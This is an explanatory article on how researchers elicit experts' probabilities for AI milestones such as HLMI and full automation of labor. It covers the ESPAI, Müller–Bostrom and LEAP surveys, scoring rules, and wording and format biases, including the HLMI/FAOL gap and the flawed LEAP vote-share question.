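# Eliciting probabilities about AI milestones from experts: survey questions, outside-view methods and known biases

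## Background: asking experts for probabilities about AI

Expert elicitation means asking people who know a subject to put numbers on something that nobody can yet measure. In artificial intelligence (AI), they usually estimate the year in which a machine will first reach a milestone, a described achievement such as folding laundry as well as a shop employee or doing every task that human workers do. Researchers have polled computer scientists about AI milestones since the early 1970s. The best-known series of polls, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), began in 2016 and surveys people with recent papers at leading AI venues. Respondents state probabilities rather than a single date, and the organisers build a forecast from them.

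### Why anyone asks

Human-level AI has never arrived before, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases, as an insurer can with house fires. Formal models of its arrival exist, but their inputs are largely guesses and their results vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists several such models, whose median arrival years range from 2052 to some time after 3000.

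Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI at the research group AI Impacts, defends asking experts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. A government that chooses between rushing a technology and regulating it carefully is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, even if nobody writes the guess down. Grace argues that without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. Her more modest reason is that a survey can test the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe, even if every forecast in it turns out wrong. This second reason is safer because a survey is direct evidence of what researchers believe and only indirect evidence of what will happen.

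Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, themselves question whether AI researchers have any special ability to forecast. They cite a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But they also note that long-run progress has been regular in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy, and in some measured AI skills such as game-playing and computer vision, and experts could use such trends. They add that an average of many predictions usually beats the prediction of one person picked at random.

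A trend helps with a milestone that lies on it, such as a score in a game, but nobody has a trend line for "every task". Averaging forecasts cancels errors that differ between people, but not errors they share. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) suspected one such shared error, a tendency for predictions of advanced AI to cluster about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made.

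### What a subjective probability is

A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief that something is true or will happen, rather than a count of past cases. It runs from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%). A choice between two lotteries can give it a definite meaning. Suppose a researcher gives a 30% probability to a laundry-folding machine arriving by 2030. She should then be indifferent between winning a prize if the machine arrives by then and winning the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn of 30 red and 70 white balls. If she prefers the first lottery, her real probability is above 30%.

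Two researchers with the same evidence can hold different subjective probabilities without either making a logical mistake. But each person's probabilities must be consistent with one another. Anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040, so the probability for 2040 cannot be lower than the one for 2030. Some respondents break this rule, and Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, excluded 12 responses whose probabilities did not rise with time.

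Many of the probabilities in AI surveys are also conditional. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume "that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and ESPAI kept the phrase for its main question. A respondent who expects a world war to halt research should leave that expectation out of her answer, so her stated date may be earlier than the date she expects.

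### One respondent's curve

A respondent might give a milestone a 10% chance of being reached within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. Each answer is a point on her cumulative distribution, the curve that shows the probability that the milestone will have been reached by each date. The curve can be drawn by plotting the three points, with years on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical, and joining them from zero upwards. Analysts usually fit a smooth curve, but straight lines are enough here.

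| Years from now | Probability by then | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | starting point |
| 5 | 10% | her answer |
| 10 | 23% | read off the line |
| 20 | 50% | her answer |
| 35 | 70% | read off the line |
| 50 | 90% | her answer |

A percentile is the date at which this curve reaches a given probability. Her 10th percentile is 5 years, meaning she sees a 10% chance that the milestone comes by then, and her 90th percentile is 50 years. Her 50th percentile, or median, is 20 years, so she thinks the milestone is as likely as not to come by then.

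The curve gives more information than the median alone. She puts 40% on the 15 years between year 5 and year 20 and another 40% on the 30 years after that, so the curve climbs steeply and then flattens. This lopsided shape is natural for a date, because the milestone can come at most 20 years before her median but any number of years after it. The last 10% covers everything beyond year 50, including the possibility that the milestone never comes.

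"Median" has a second use that is easy to confuse with this one. If 100 respondents each name the year by which they think a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, the median of those 100 years is the middle of the range of opinions in the group. The median of a single curve instead describes one person's uncertainty. Headline dates in this field often involve both medians.

### Calibration and the Brier score

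Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if about 70 in every 100 events to which she gave that probability occur. A single event cannot show whether she is well calibrated, because a 70% forecast allows for both outcomes.

Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. Someone who gives 40% to each of ten milestones, four of which then arrive on time, has perfect calibration and has not told anyone which four to expect. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, penalises this failure as well as poor calibration. For *N* forecasts with probabilities *p* and outcomes *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is the average squared error:

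Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster's score is the average squared error of their probabilities, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to a milestone that arrives by its date and 30% to one that does not. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the score is 0.065. A person who answered 50% to both would score 0.25. A bolder forecaster who answered 100% and 80% would have squared errors of 0 and 0.64 and a score of 0.32, which is worse than answering 50% to both.

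Squaring the error also means that a forecaster gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting her true belief. If she believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². The derivative with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), which is zero only at *q* = *p*. If she believes the probability is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30.

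Experts' calibration cannot be judged from a single event, such as the arrival of machines that can do everything, which is also perhaps decades away. Survey organisers therefore add questions about nearer milestones. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked conference attendees four such questions in 2018. Two were about self-driving cars, one for the end of 2019 and the other for the end of 2021. The third was about milestones at the AI company DeepMind, and the fourth was about a very near-term event, such as an AI beating a professional team at the video game Dota 2.

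Fixed dates create a scoring problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an event that is forecast for 7 July 2020 but happens on 14 July. A high probability for 7 July earns a bad score, though most people would call the forecast close. Asking for a whole cumulative distribution reduces the problem because it also includes a probability for 14 July.

### The surveys since 2012

Early polls were small. Müller and Bostrom trace them back to one by the AI researcher Donald Michie, who reported in 1973 on the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists. Later organisers polled 21 people at a 2009 conference and 35 at another in 2011. Müller and Bostrom wanted a broader picture, and in 2012 and 2013 they sent a questionnaire to four groups:

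- participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (43 of 88 replied);
- participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, the attempt to build AI with general rather than specialised ability (72 of 111);
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (26 of about 250);
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI (29 of 100).

Their milestone was "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human." They coined the term to avoid "human-level" and other phrases that might provoke resistance or suggest a particular camp. One expert still wrote back that the notion of a typical human made no sense to them, but eventually agreed to answer.

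Before giving dates, respondents picked from a list the research approaches they thought most likely to lead to HLMI. The organisers hoped this would make them think about what HLMI involves. Respondents then chose the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI, from a menu that ran from 2012 to 5000, or ticked a box marked "never". The median year for 50% was 2040. The abstract gives "2040-2050", which matches the range of medians across the separate groups. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of these figures, so the figures overstate the group's confidence that HLMI will ever arrive.

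The obvious weakness of Müller and Bostrom's survey is its mix of respondents. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) counts only the 29 highly cited authors as leading experts and notes that the largest group came from the AGI conferences. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences behind two of the four samples, which meant that many respondents knew who was running the survey.

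*AI Progress Estimate* describes an informal poll that Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, conducted over the same years. He asked people he met at conferences and workshops how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers. He had about 15 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*.

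The first ESPAI, in 2016, took as its population all authors at the 2015 meetings of two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, instead of personal contacts and mixed groups. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues made Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI stricter. In ESPAI, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The two surveys therefore use the same term for different milestones, and other things being equal, ESPAI's should come later. ESPAI also gave some respondents probabilities and asked for the years (the fixed-probabilities format), and gave others years and asked for the probabilities (the fixed-years format).

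Zhang and colleagues polled authors from the same two conferences in 2019 but used their own definition, which required machines to do only "almost all" economically relevant tasks. They also resurveyed the 2016 respondents using the 2016 wording and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. In 2022 AI Impacts repeated the original survey with almost identical questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the headline date as 2059, while the later journal paper gives 2060. The 2023 survey expanded the population from two publication venues to six. AI Impacts ran a fourth Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2024 and was still describing the results as "coming soon" in 2025.

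The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, surveys the same panel repeatedly instead of drawing a new sample every few years. The panel consists of AI scientists, economists and other specialists, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the organisers started the project because little work had systematically mapped what experts and the public believe about AI. The panel's date for AGI comes from its eighth wave, reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

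| Survey | Conducted | Replies | Question | Headline date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 of 549 | years for 10%, 50% and 90% | 2040 |
| Hanson | 2012–17 | about 15 | share of the distance covered in 20 years | at least a century away |
| ESPAI 2016, Grace and colleagues | May–June 2016 | 352 of 1,634 | both formats | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues | from September 2019 | 524 of 2,652; 296 used for forecasts | both formats, looser definition | 2060 |
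| ESPAI 2022, AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | 738 of about 4,271 | both formats | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 of about 20,000 | both formats | 2047 |
| LEAP, wave 8, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | 264 experts and superforecasters answered both wave 1 and wave 8 | year in which most panelists will agree that AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2050 |

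Each headline date except Hanson's is the year by which the milestone had an estimated 50% chance of happening. The dates are not directly comparable over time because the milestone, the people asked and the method of calculation all change from row to row.

### The steps of a survey

Survey organisers first word the question, describing the milestone closely enough that two readers would agree on whether it had happened. They then choose whether to fix the probabilities and ask for years, fix the years and ask for probabilities, or ask about progress so far and work out the date from the answers. Next they decide whom to invite and how to persuade busy or uninterested people to reply as well as keen ones. Respondents often answer quickly; the 2016 ESPAI took about 12 minutes. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and choose a method for combining the curves into one aggregate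 forecast. Once enough of the dates have passed, they score the forecasts by comparing them with events.

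## How the milestone is worded

Readers will agree on whether a milestone has happened only if its wording specifies how well the machine must perform, how much it may cost, and whether a laboratory demonstration is enough. According to AI Impacts, ESPAI's organisers tested their questions by having people say aloud what they thought each one meant as they took the survey. Even so, two descriptions of nearly the same milestone have produced forecasts more than sixty years apart.

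### Feasible, whether or not anyone does it

Respondents estimate when narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, will be "feasible". Grace and colleagues define this as the time when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a ...", and tell respondents to ignore whether any lab would want to. One task is for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. Without the instruction, a respondent's date for that robot would depend partly on whether she expects anyone to pay for it.

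The clause makes scoring harder, though. A lab that builds the robot proves that the task was feasible, but if no lab tries, nobody can prove that it was infeasible. It is therefore easier to show that a forecast was too late than that it was too early. The exact date also remains uncertain, since a task can be feasible for a year or more before the first demonstration.

HLMI and a related milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), come with a similar instruction: "Think feasibility, not adoption." A country could reserve surgery for human surgeons by law and still have machines that meet both definitions. Respondents also set aside any aspect of the work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage (the example given is serving on a jury). Some such exception is necessary, because otherwise a single job reserved for humans would prevent the milestone from ever being reached. But the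 exception is vague. One respondent may exclude only jurors, while another also excludes much of nursing and teaching because patients and pupils want a human being, and so forecasts an easier milestone.

Only some definitions limit cost. HLMI requires machines to work "more cheaply" than people, whereas the feasibility clause for narrow tasks sets no cost limit. A robot that folded shirts perfectly at a thousand dollars each would make laundry folding feasible but would not count towards HLMI. LEAP's organisers have used two different cost limits. In a 2025 question about scenarios for AI progress, a capability counted only if the computing cost no more than the salary of a suitable professional for the same working time. In their 2026 question about AGI, the machine could cost up to five times as much as the human labour.

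The level of ability that the milestone requires also matters. In *Some survey results!*, Grace (2017) reports that the median respondent to the 2016 question most like those in earlier surveys gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2057, while the medians in the earlier surveys ranged from 2035 to 2050. She found the later date surprising after several years of rapid progress in machine learning, but less so given that the 2016 definition was stricter. Her team had adopted it partly because they feared that earlier respondents had pictured a fairly low level of performance. The respondents had also changed, so the comparison cannot show how many of the extra years came from the definition.

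### Testing two of the tasks

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the full text of the narrow tasks, which the organisers have reused in later surveys with small edits. By 2023 there were 39 tasks. Each respondent saw four, and each task received about 250 estimates.

The laundry task is to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee." This is a good milestone in most respects because it names a comparison group and a point within that group, and it covers both speed and quality. But it doesn't specify the state of the laundry at the start. A shop employee mostly refolds clean garments of known types on a flat table, while a household robot would face a tangled heap that includes socks. The wording also allows special-purpose machinery. If a cabinet could fold only T-shirts, but faster than any employee, some readers would say it met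 the milestone and others would not. The organisers restricted the hardware in other tasks. The task of assembling any LEGO set from its instructions specifies "non-specialized robotics hardware", and the running task specifies a bipedal body.

The mathematics task is harder to settle because nearly every term needs interpretation. A machine must "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today", and must also come up with the theorems. "Routinely" could mean every week or every time somebody asks. "Autonomously" may or may not allow a mathematician to choose the field, discard dull results and write the introduction. Journals select papers for interest as well as correctness, so whether a theorem is publishable depends on editors' tastes. In later surveys, it is unclear whether "today" refers to 2016 or the survey year. The requirement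 to generate the theorems matters most. On a strict reading, a machine that proved a famous conjecture people had given it would not have reached this milestone, but someone who skimmed the text and remembered only "prove publishable theorems" would think it had.

Other tasks show how limiting resources can turn an old achievement into an open problem. By the time of the 2016 survey, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best human players of the board game Go. The survey task was to defeat the best players after training on only as many games as those players have played. The organisers told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself and that Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. A respondent who missed the limit on training games would have been predicting when something would happen that already had.

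### Every task and every occupation

The largest known wording effect in these surveys comes from the two broadest milestones, HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI requires machines to beat human workers at every task, while FAOL is defined in terms of occupations. Respondents first read that an occupation is "fully automatable" when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL then means that all occupations are fully automatable, in the sense that such machines "could be built" for any of them.

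An occupation is either a large task or a bundle of smaller ones. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so HLMI cannot arrive before FAOL. The words "could be built" make FAOL even easier to reach, since they allow for machines that nobody has made yet. Anyone who accepts this reasoning should date FAOL no later than HLMI, but the aggregate forecasts have put FAOL later every time.

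| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the gap between the dates is unlikely to come from pessimists getting one question and optimists the other. Random assignment also meant that hardly any respondents saw both questions and could notice the contradiction. The dates are closer together at lower probabilities, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037.

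The raw answers from 2016, in the table below, show where the problem is. The numbers of years come from people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format. The last column comes from those who answered in the fixed-years format, which tends to produce later forecasts for any milestone. All figures are medians of the individual answers, as reported by AI Impacts.

| Milestone | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Probability within 20 years |
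|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 20% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 1% |
| An occupation among the last to go | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% |
| Full automation of labor | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0.01% |
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 10% |

The median respondent put machines that can do every task 40 years away, machines that can do the single job of AI researcher 50 years away, and full automation of labor 90 years away. The answers about occupations are also slightly inconsistent with each other, because the 50% date for the late occupation is ten years after the date for all occupations together.

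Grace points out that the two 20-year probabilities, 10% and 0.01%, differ by a factor of a thousand. The ratio is correct but makes the disagreement sound more precise than it is. A person who types 0.01% most likely means "practically no chance" and could as easily have typed 0.1%, which would have cut the ratio to a hundred. The gap between 40 and 90 years is a better measure of how much the two groups' expectations differed.

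### What could explain the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the difference, but they mention several candidates, including the questions that come before FAOL. Respondents first date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then think of an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last automated, and date that too. A respondent who has just written "100 years" for that occupation can hardly write "40 years" for all occupations. The HLMI group did not answer these questions first and may never have thought of a job that is hard to automate.

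This explanation fits the 2016 medians well, since the date for full automation is close to the date for the late occupation and far from the dates for truck drivers and salespeople. It does not show which group gave the better forecast. The occupations group had thought more about obstacles, which ought to help, but they had been led to one particular obstacle, and someone looking for the job that is hardest to automate may overestimate that difficulty.

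Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, offers a mechanism. Its central idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, and the judged probability of A as against B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

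where *s* stands for support. A description that spells out its parts usually gathers more support than a short one that covers the same ground, because the parts remind people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook.

All occupations are automated by a given year only if there are no exceptions, and the list of occupations brings possible exceptions to mind. Suppose that "all automated by 2060" and "not yet" start with equal support, so that the judged probability of full automation by 2060 is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If thinking about surgeons, AI researchers and an occupation likely to be automated last triples the support for "not yet", the probability drops to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The theory therefore predicts that the occupations group should give later dates.

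Whether it predicts a gap this large is less clear. For a person to move from 10% to 0.01%, the odds against the milestone would have to rise from 9:1 to 9,999:1, so the support for "not yet" would have to grow more than a thousandfold. Half a dozen questions about jobs seem unlikely to do that, even allowing for the imprecision of very small answers. Since FAOL always follows the named occupations, the published results cannot separate this effect from that of the word "occupation" itself.

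A second difference between the questions is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. The FAOL group could allow for wars and economic collapse, which would push their dates back. If this explained the whole gap, and disruption always prevented the milestone, the FAOL probability at any date would equal the HLMI probability times the chance of no disruption by then. In the 2016 medians, HLMI is a little under 90% and FAOL is 50% at around 90 years, which implies a roughly 45% chance of disruption. A pessimistic respondent might believe that. But at 50 years, HLMI is above 50% and FAOL is 10%, which implies at least an 80% chance, and disruption cannot be more likely within 50 years than within 90. At 20 years, the fixed-years answers would require a 99.9% chance of disruption. The missing assumption may therefore explain some of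 the gap at long range, but very little of it in the first few decades.

Respondents may not take "every task" to include whole jobs. "Task" suggests something short with a clear end, like translating a page or folding a shirt. An occupation also involves deciding what to do next, coping with odd cases, and answering for the result when something goes wrong. A researcher could believe that machines will soon beat people at every item on a long list of tasks but won't replace surgeons for decades. Grace gives a related warning about the published timeline, on which AI research appears to be much harder than mathematics research. The AI research milestone is an occupation, "AI researcher", while the mathematics one is a narrow task. She would expect an occupation called "math researcher" to come later than that task.

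This reading makes the answers sensible, but if "every task" leaves out the parts of a job that connect its tasks, the HLMI date of 2047 is not a forecast of when machines could replace all workers, though readers commonly take it for one. Different readings and the named occupations that precede the FAOL question are the two most plausible explanations. They probably work together, because naming a surgeon can remind respondents of everything a surgeon does. The organisers could test this by putting the FAOL question to some respondents without the preceding occupations and with the disruption clause added.

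The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates limits the usefulness of either one. It is five times as large as the 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023. Even the direction of the trend has depended on the question. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date 28 years later, though both moved earlier in 2023. This weakens a common defence of surveys with a known framing effect, which is that the trend remains meaningful as long as the wording stays fixed. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions, which at least stops readers from choosing the date they prefer.

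### Letting a panel decide

Even careful definitions may not settle whether a milestone such as "AGI exists" or "progress has been rapid" has been reached. No instrument measures either, and experts may still disagree when the date arrives. Organisers can instead define the milestone by a later vote, so that it counts as reached if enough members of a named panel say so. Researchers call this intersubjective resolution. It gives the organisers a definite result they can use to score forecasts and reward accuracy.

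The drawback is that respondents must now forecast what people will say rather than what machines will do. A respondent who thinks her fellow panelists are easily impressed should give a higher number than her own view of the technology would justify. The organisers must also choose whether to ask for the probability that a majority will say yes or the share of the panel that will say yes. Both answers are percentages, so people easily confuse them.

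The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake in 2025, in its first report on LEAP. One question described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The question then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for the general level of progress. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

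*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out the problem. It compared the survey answers to an election forecast. If a model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning is not 55% and may well be 80% or 90%. The post also gave the example of a question about what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. In any realistic future the share will be close to 0% or 100%, so a person who thinks an eruption slightly more likely than not might answer 100%, and a person who thinks it slightly less likely might answer 0%, even though both believe the probability is near 50%.

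A vote share can nevertheless contain information about a probability, and a short formula shows how much. Let *p* be a respondent's probability that progress will really be rapid. Let *a* be the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it were, and *b* the share who would choose it even if it were not. The average share she should expect is

expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

If the panel always recognises the truth, *a* is 100%, *b* is 0%, and the expected share equals *p*. This is the one simple case in which the institute's original sentence would have been right, provided respondents reported an average rather than the most likely share. Under other assumptions, an answer of 23% fits a wide range of beliefs.

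| Would pick "rapid" if progress is rapid | Would pick "rapid" if it is not | Implied probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

These percentages are illustrative, since the survey did not ask for *a* and *b*. But a panel could plausibly disagree about how to describe the state of AI. One of the LEAP report's authors, replying to the post, said that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025, while the post's author considered that scenario close to AGI.

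The same reply defended the use of probabilities, arguing that the question relied on the crowd's judgement to settle which scenario had happened, but agreed that the report should say "best matching". By 2 December the institute had rewritten the passage, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still repeated the earlier version in a blog post that month, telling readers that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

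Some respondents probably misread the question, since even the people who wrote it misdescribed it, and correcting the report could not change their answers. These respondents would have given their own probability of rapid progress instead of a share of votes. Haste doesn't obviously explain the mistake, since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys. The 23% probably mixes the two kinds of answer in unknown proportions. The organisers could have avoided this by asking both questions, then scoring the answers about votes and reporting the panelists' own probabilities.

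The post's original complaint was that the question had no option below the slow scenario. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The worry is that respondents will take this bottom option for the least that could reasonably happen and raise their other estimates to match. The report's author replied that "best matching" also covers any slower future, that the panel was able to understand this, and that more scenarios would have made a long question longer. This reply settles how to count the votes, but only a second version of the question with a lower bottom option could show whether the scale influenced them.

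### LEAP's date for AGI

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel a better-designed question about AGI, again settled by a vote. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and the system may cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it happened at all.

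This definition avoids several of the weaknesses described above. It fixes the human standard at a stated year, so the target does not rise as people learn to work with AI. It leaves out physical work, which makes it easier to reach than HLMI, and it requires only 90% of tasks, so one difficult task cannot delay the milestone. But it is hard to keep to a single wording. A footnote in the announcement of the results describes the AGI forecasts as estimates of when a commercial system will first beat "top human performance" at nearly all non-physical work. Top performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, and the footnote mentions neither occupations nor cost.

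The median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Reporting a "median forecast of 2050" therefore omits the 20% probability of no agreement this century. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the unconditional probability.

| By the year | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Unconditional probability |
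|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of an agreed AGI by 2050. That chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts this at about 2057, seven years after the headline date. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their answers imply about a 40% chance by 2047.

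These products are approximate because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. For example, one panelist might give an 80% probability of agreement before 2100 and, if it comes by then, a 20% probability that it comes by 2050. A second might give 50% and 50%, and a third 95% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the panelists' own unconditional probabilities of agreement by 2050 are 16%, 25% and about 86%, with a median of 25%. An exact figure would require multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

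LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2047 are not comparable, so their closeness is not evidence that experts have barely changed their minds since 2023. ESPAI's date assumes undisrupted science, while LEAP's assumes that the milestone arrives this century and that a panel recognizes it. LEAP's definition also refers to "every" occupation, and ESPAI got far later dates when it asked about occupations than when it asked about tasks. If LEAP's wording had the same effect, its panelists may be more optimistic about the technology than their date suggests.

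### Small probabilities and example odds

Wording has its largest effects on probabilities near zero. In a 2023 experiment cited by Grace and colleagues, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute and colleagues asked college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. In a follow-up, the researchers first showed examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to fill in the *X* in "a 1-in-*X* chance". The median was then 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% and 1 in 30 million, which differ by a factor of 600,000.

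The follow-up changed both the unit of the answer and the examples, so it does not show which mattered more. Either change could have lowered the answers. People who answer in percentages tend to choose whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%, or 1 in 100. A respondent who has just read about lightning will look for an answer on a scale that runs into the millions. Most people have no settled belief about whether extinction is a 1-in-100 or a 1-in-100,000 risk, so they rely on cues in the question. Karger said in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

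Grace and colleagues say AI researchers may be less suggestible than the public because they work with numbers and know the subject. In their survey, people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of extinction risk, when they should have given lower ones if high estimates came from inexperience with small probabilities. This is weak evidence, because people who already consider a risk serious are more likely to spend time thinking about it. ESPAI also asked several versions of its extinction question, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. But every version asked for a percentage, so their agreement doesn't show what the same researchers would have answered after reading about lightning.

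The danger is smaller for milestone dates, because a 50% probability is far from zero. It still affects the early end of the curve, where a respondent has to decide whether the probability of full automation of labor within 20 years is 1%, 0.01% or zero.

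## Fixed probabilities and fixed years: two ways to ask when

When ESPAI asks about the timing of a milestone, it gives half of its respondents fixed years and asks for probabilities, so only they have to choose between 1%, 0.01% and zero. It gives the other half three fixed probabilities and asks for years. In all three published surveys, the people who supplied years forecast earlier dates than the people who supplied probabilities, although the format should make no difference. In 2023, the group that supplied years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, compared with 34 years for the group that supplied probabilities.

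### The two questions

According to AI Impacts, the fixed-probabilities question for narrow tasks such as folding laundry reads "How many years until you think the following AI tasks will be feasible", followed by blanks for "a small chance (10%)", "an even chance (50%)" and "a high chance (90%)". The fixed-years question asks "How likely do you think it is" that the same tasks will be feasible within the next 10, 20 and 50 years. Both versions define "feasible" in the same words.

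The HLMI question is a little plainer. The 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire asks for the number of years until "a 10% probability of HLMI existing", then for 50% and 90%, without the words "small", "even" and "high". Its fixed-years version asks about 10, 20 and 40 years. The 40 was a typing mistake for 50 in the 2016 survey, and Grace and colleagues kept it so that the later surveys would match the first.

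The survey software randomly assigns respondents to the two formats in a one-to-one ratio. Each respondent uses the same format throughout, because the organisers wanted to avoid the confusion of switching. In 2023, the HLMI question had 875 usable answers in the fixed-probabilities format and 837 in the fixed-years format. With groups that large, random assignment makes it unlikely that one has many more optimists than the other. But because each respondent sees only one format, ESPAI cannot show whether an individual researcher would give contradictory answers in the two.

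### Why the answers ought to agree

Grace and colleagues describe the two formats as ways of sampling different points on one cumulative distribution. If *F*(*t*) is a respondent's probability that the milestone will have arrived within *t* years, the fixed-years question asks for *F*(10), *F*(20) and *F*(50). The fixed-probabilities question asks for the values of *t* at which *F*(*t*) equals 10%, 50% and 90%.

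A consistent respondent's answers lie on the same probability curve in either format. The earlier respondent, who sees a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, would have to answer 50% for 20 years and 90% for 50 years if asked about fixed years. Her answer for 10 years could be anything from 10% to 50%, depending on how her curve runs between 5 and 20 years (a straight line gives 23%).

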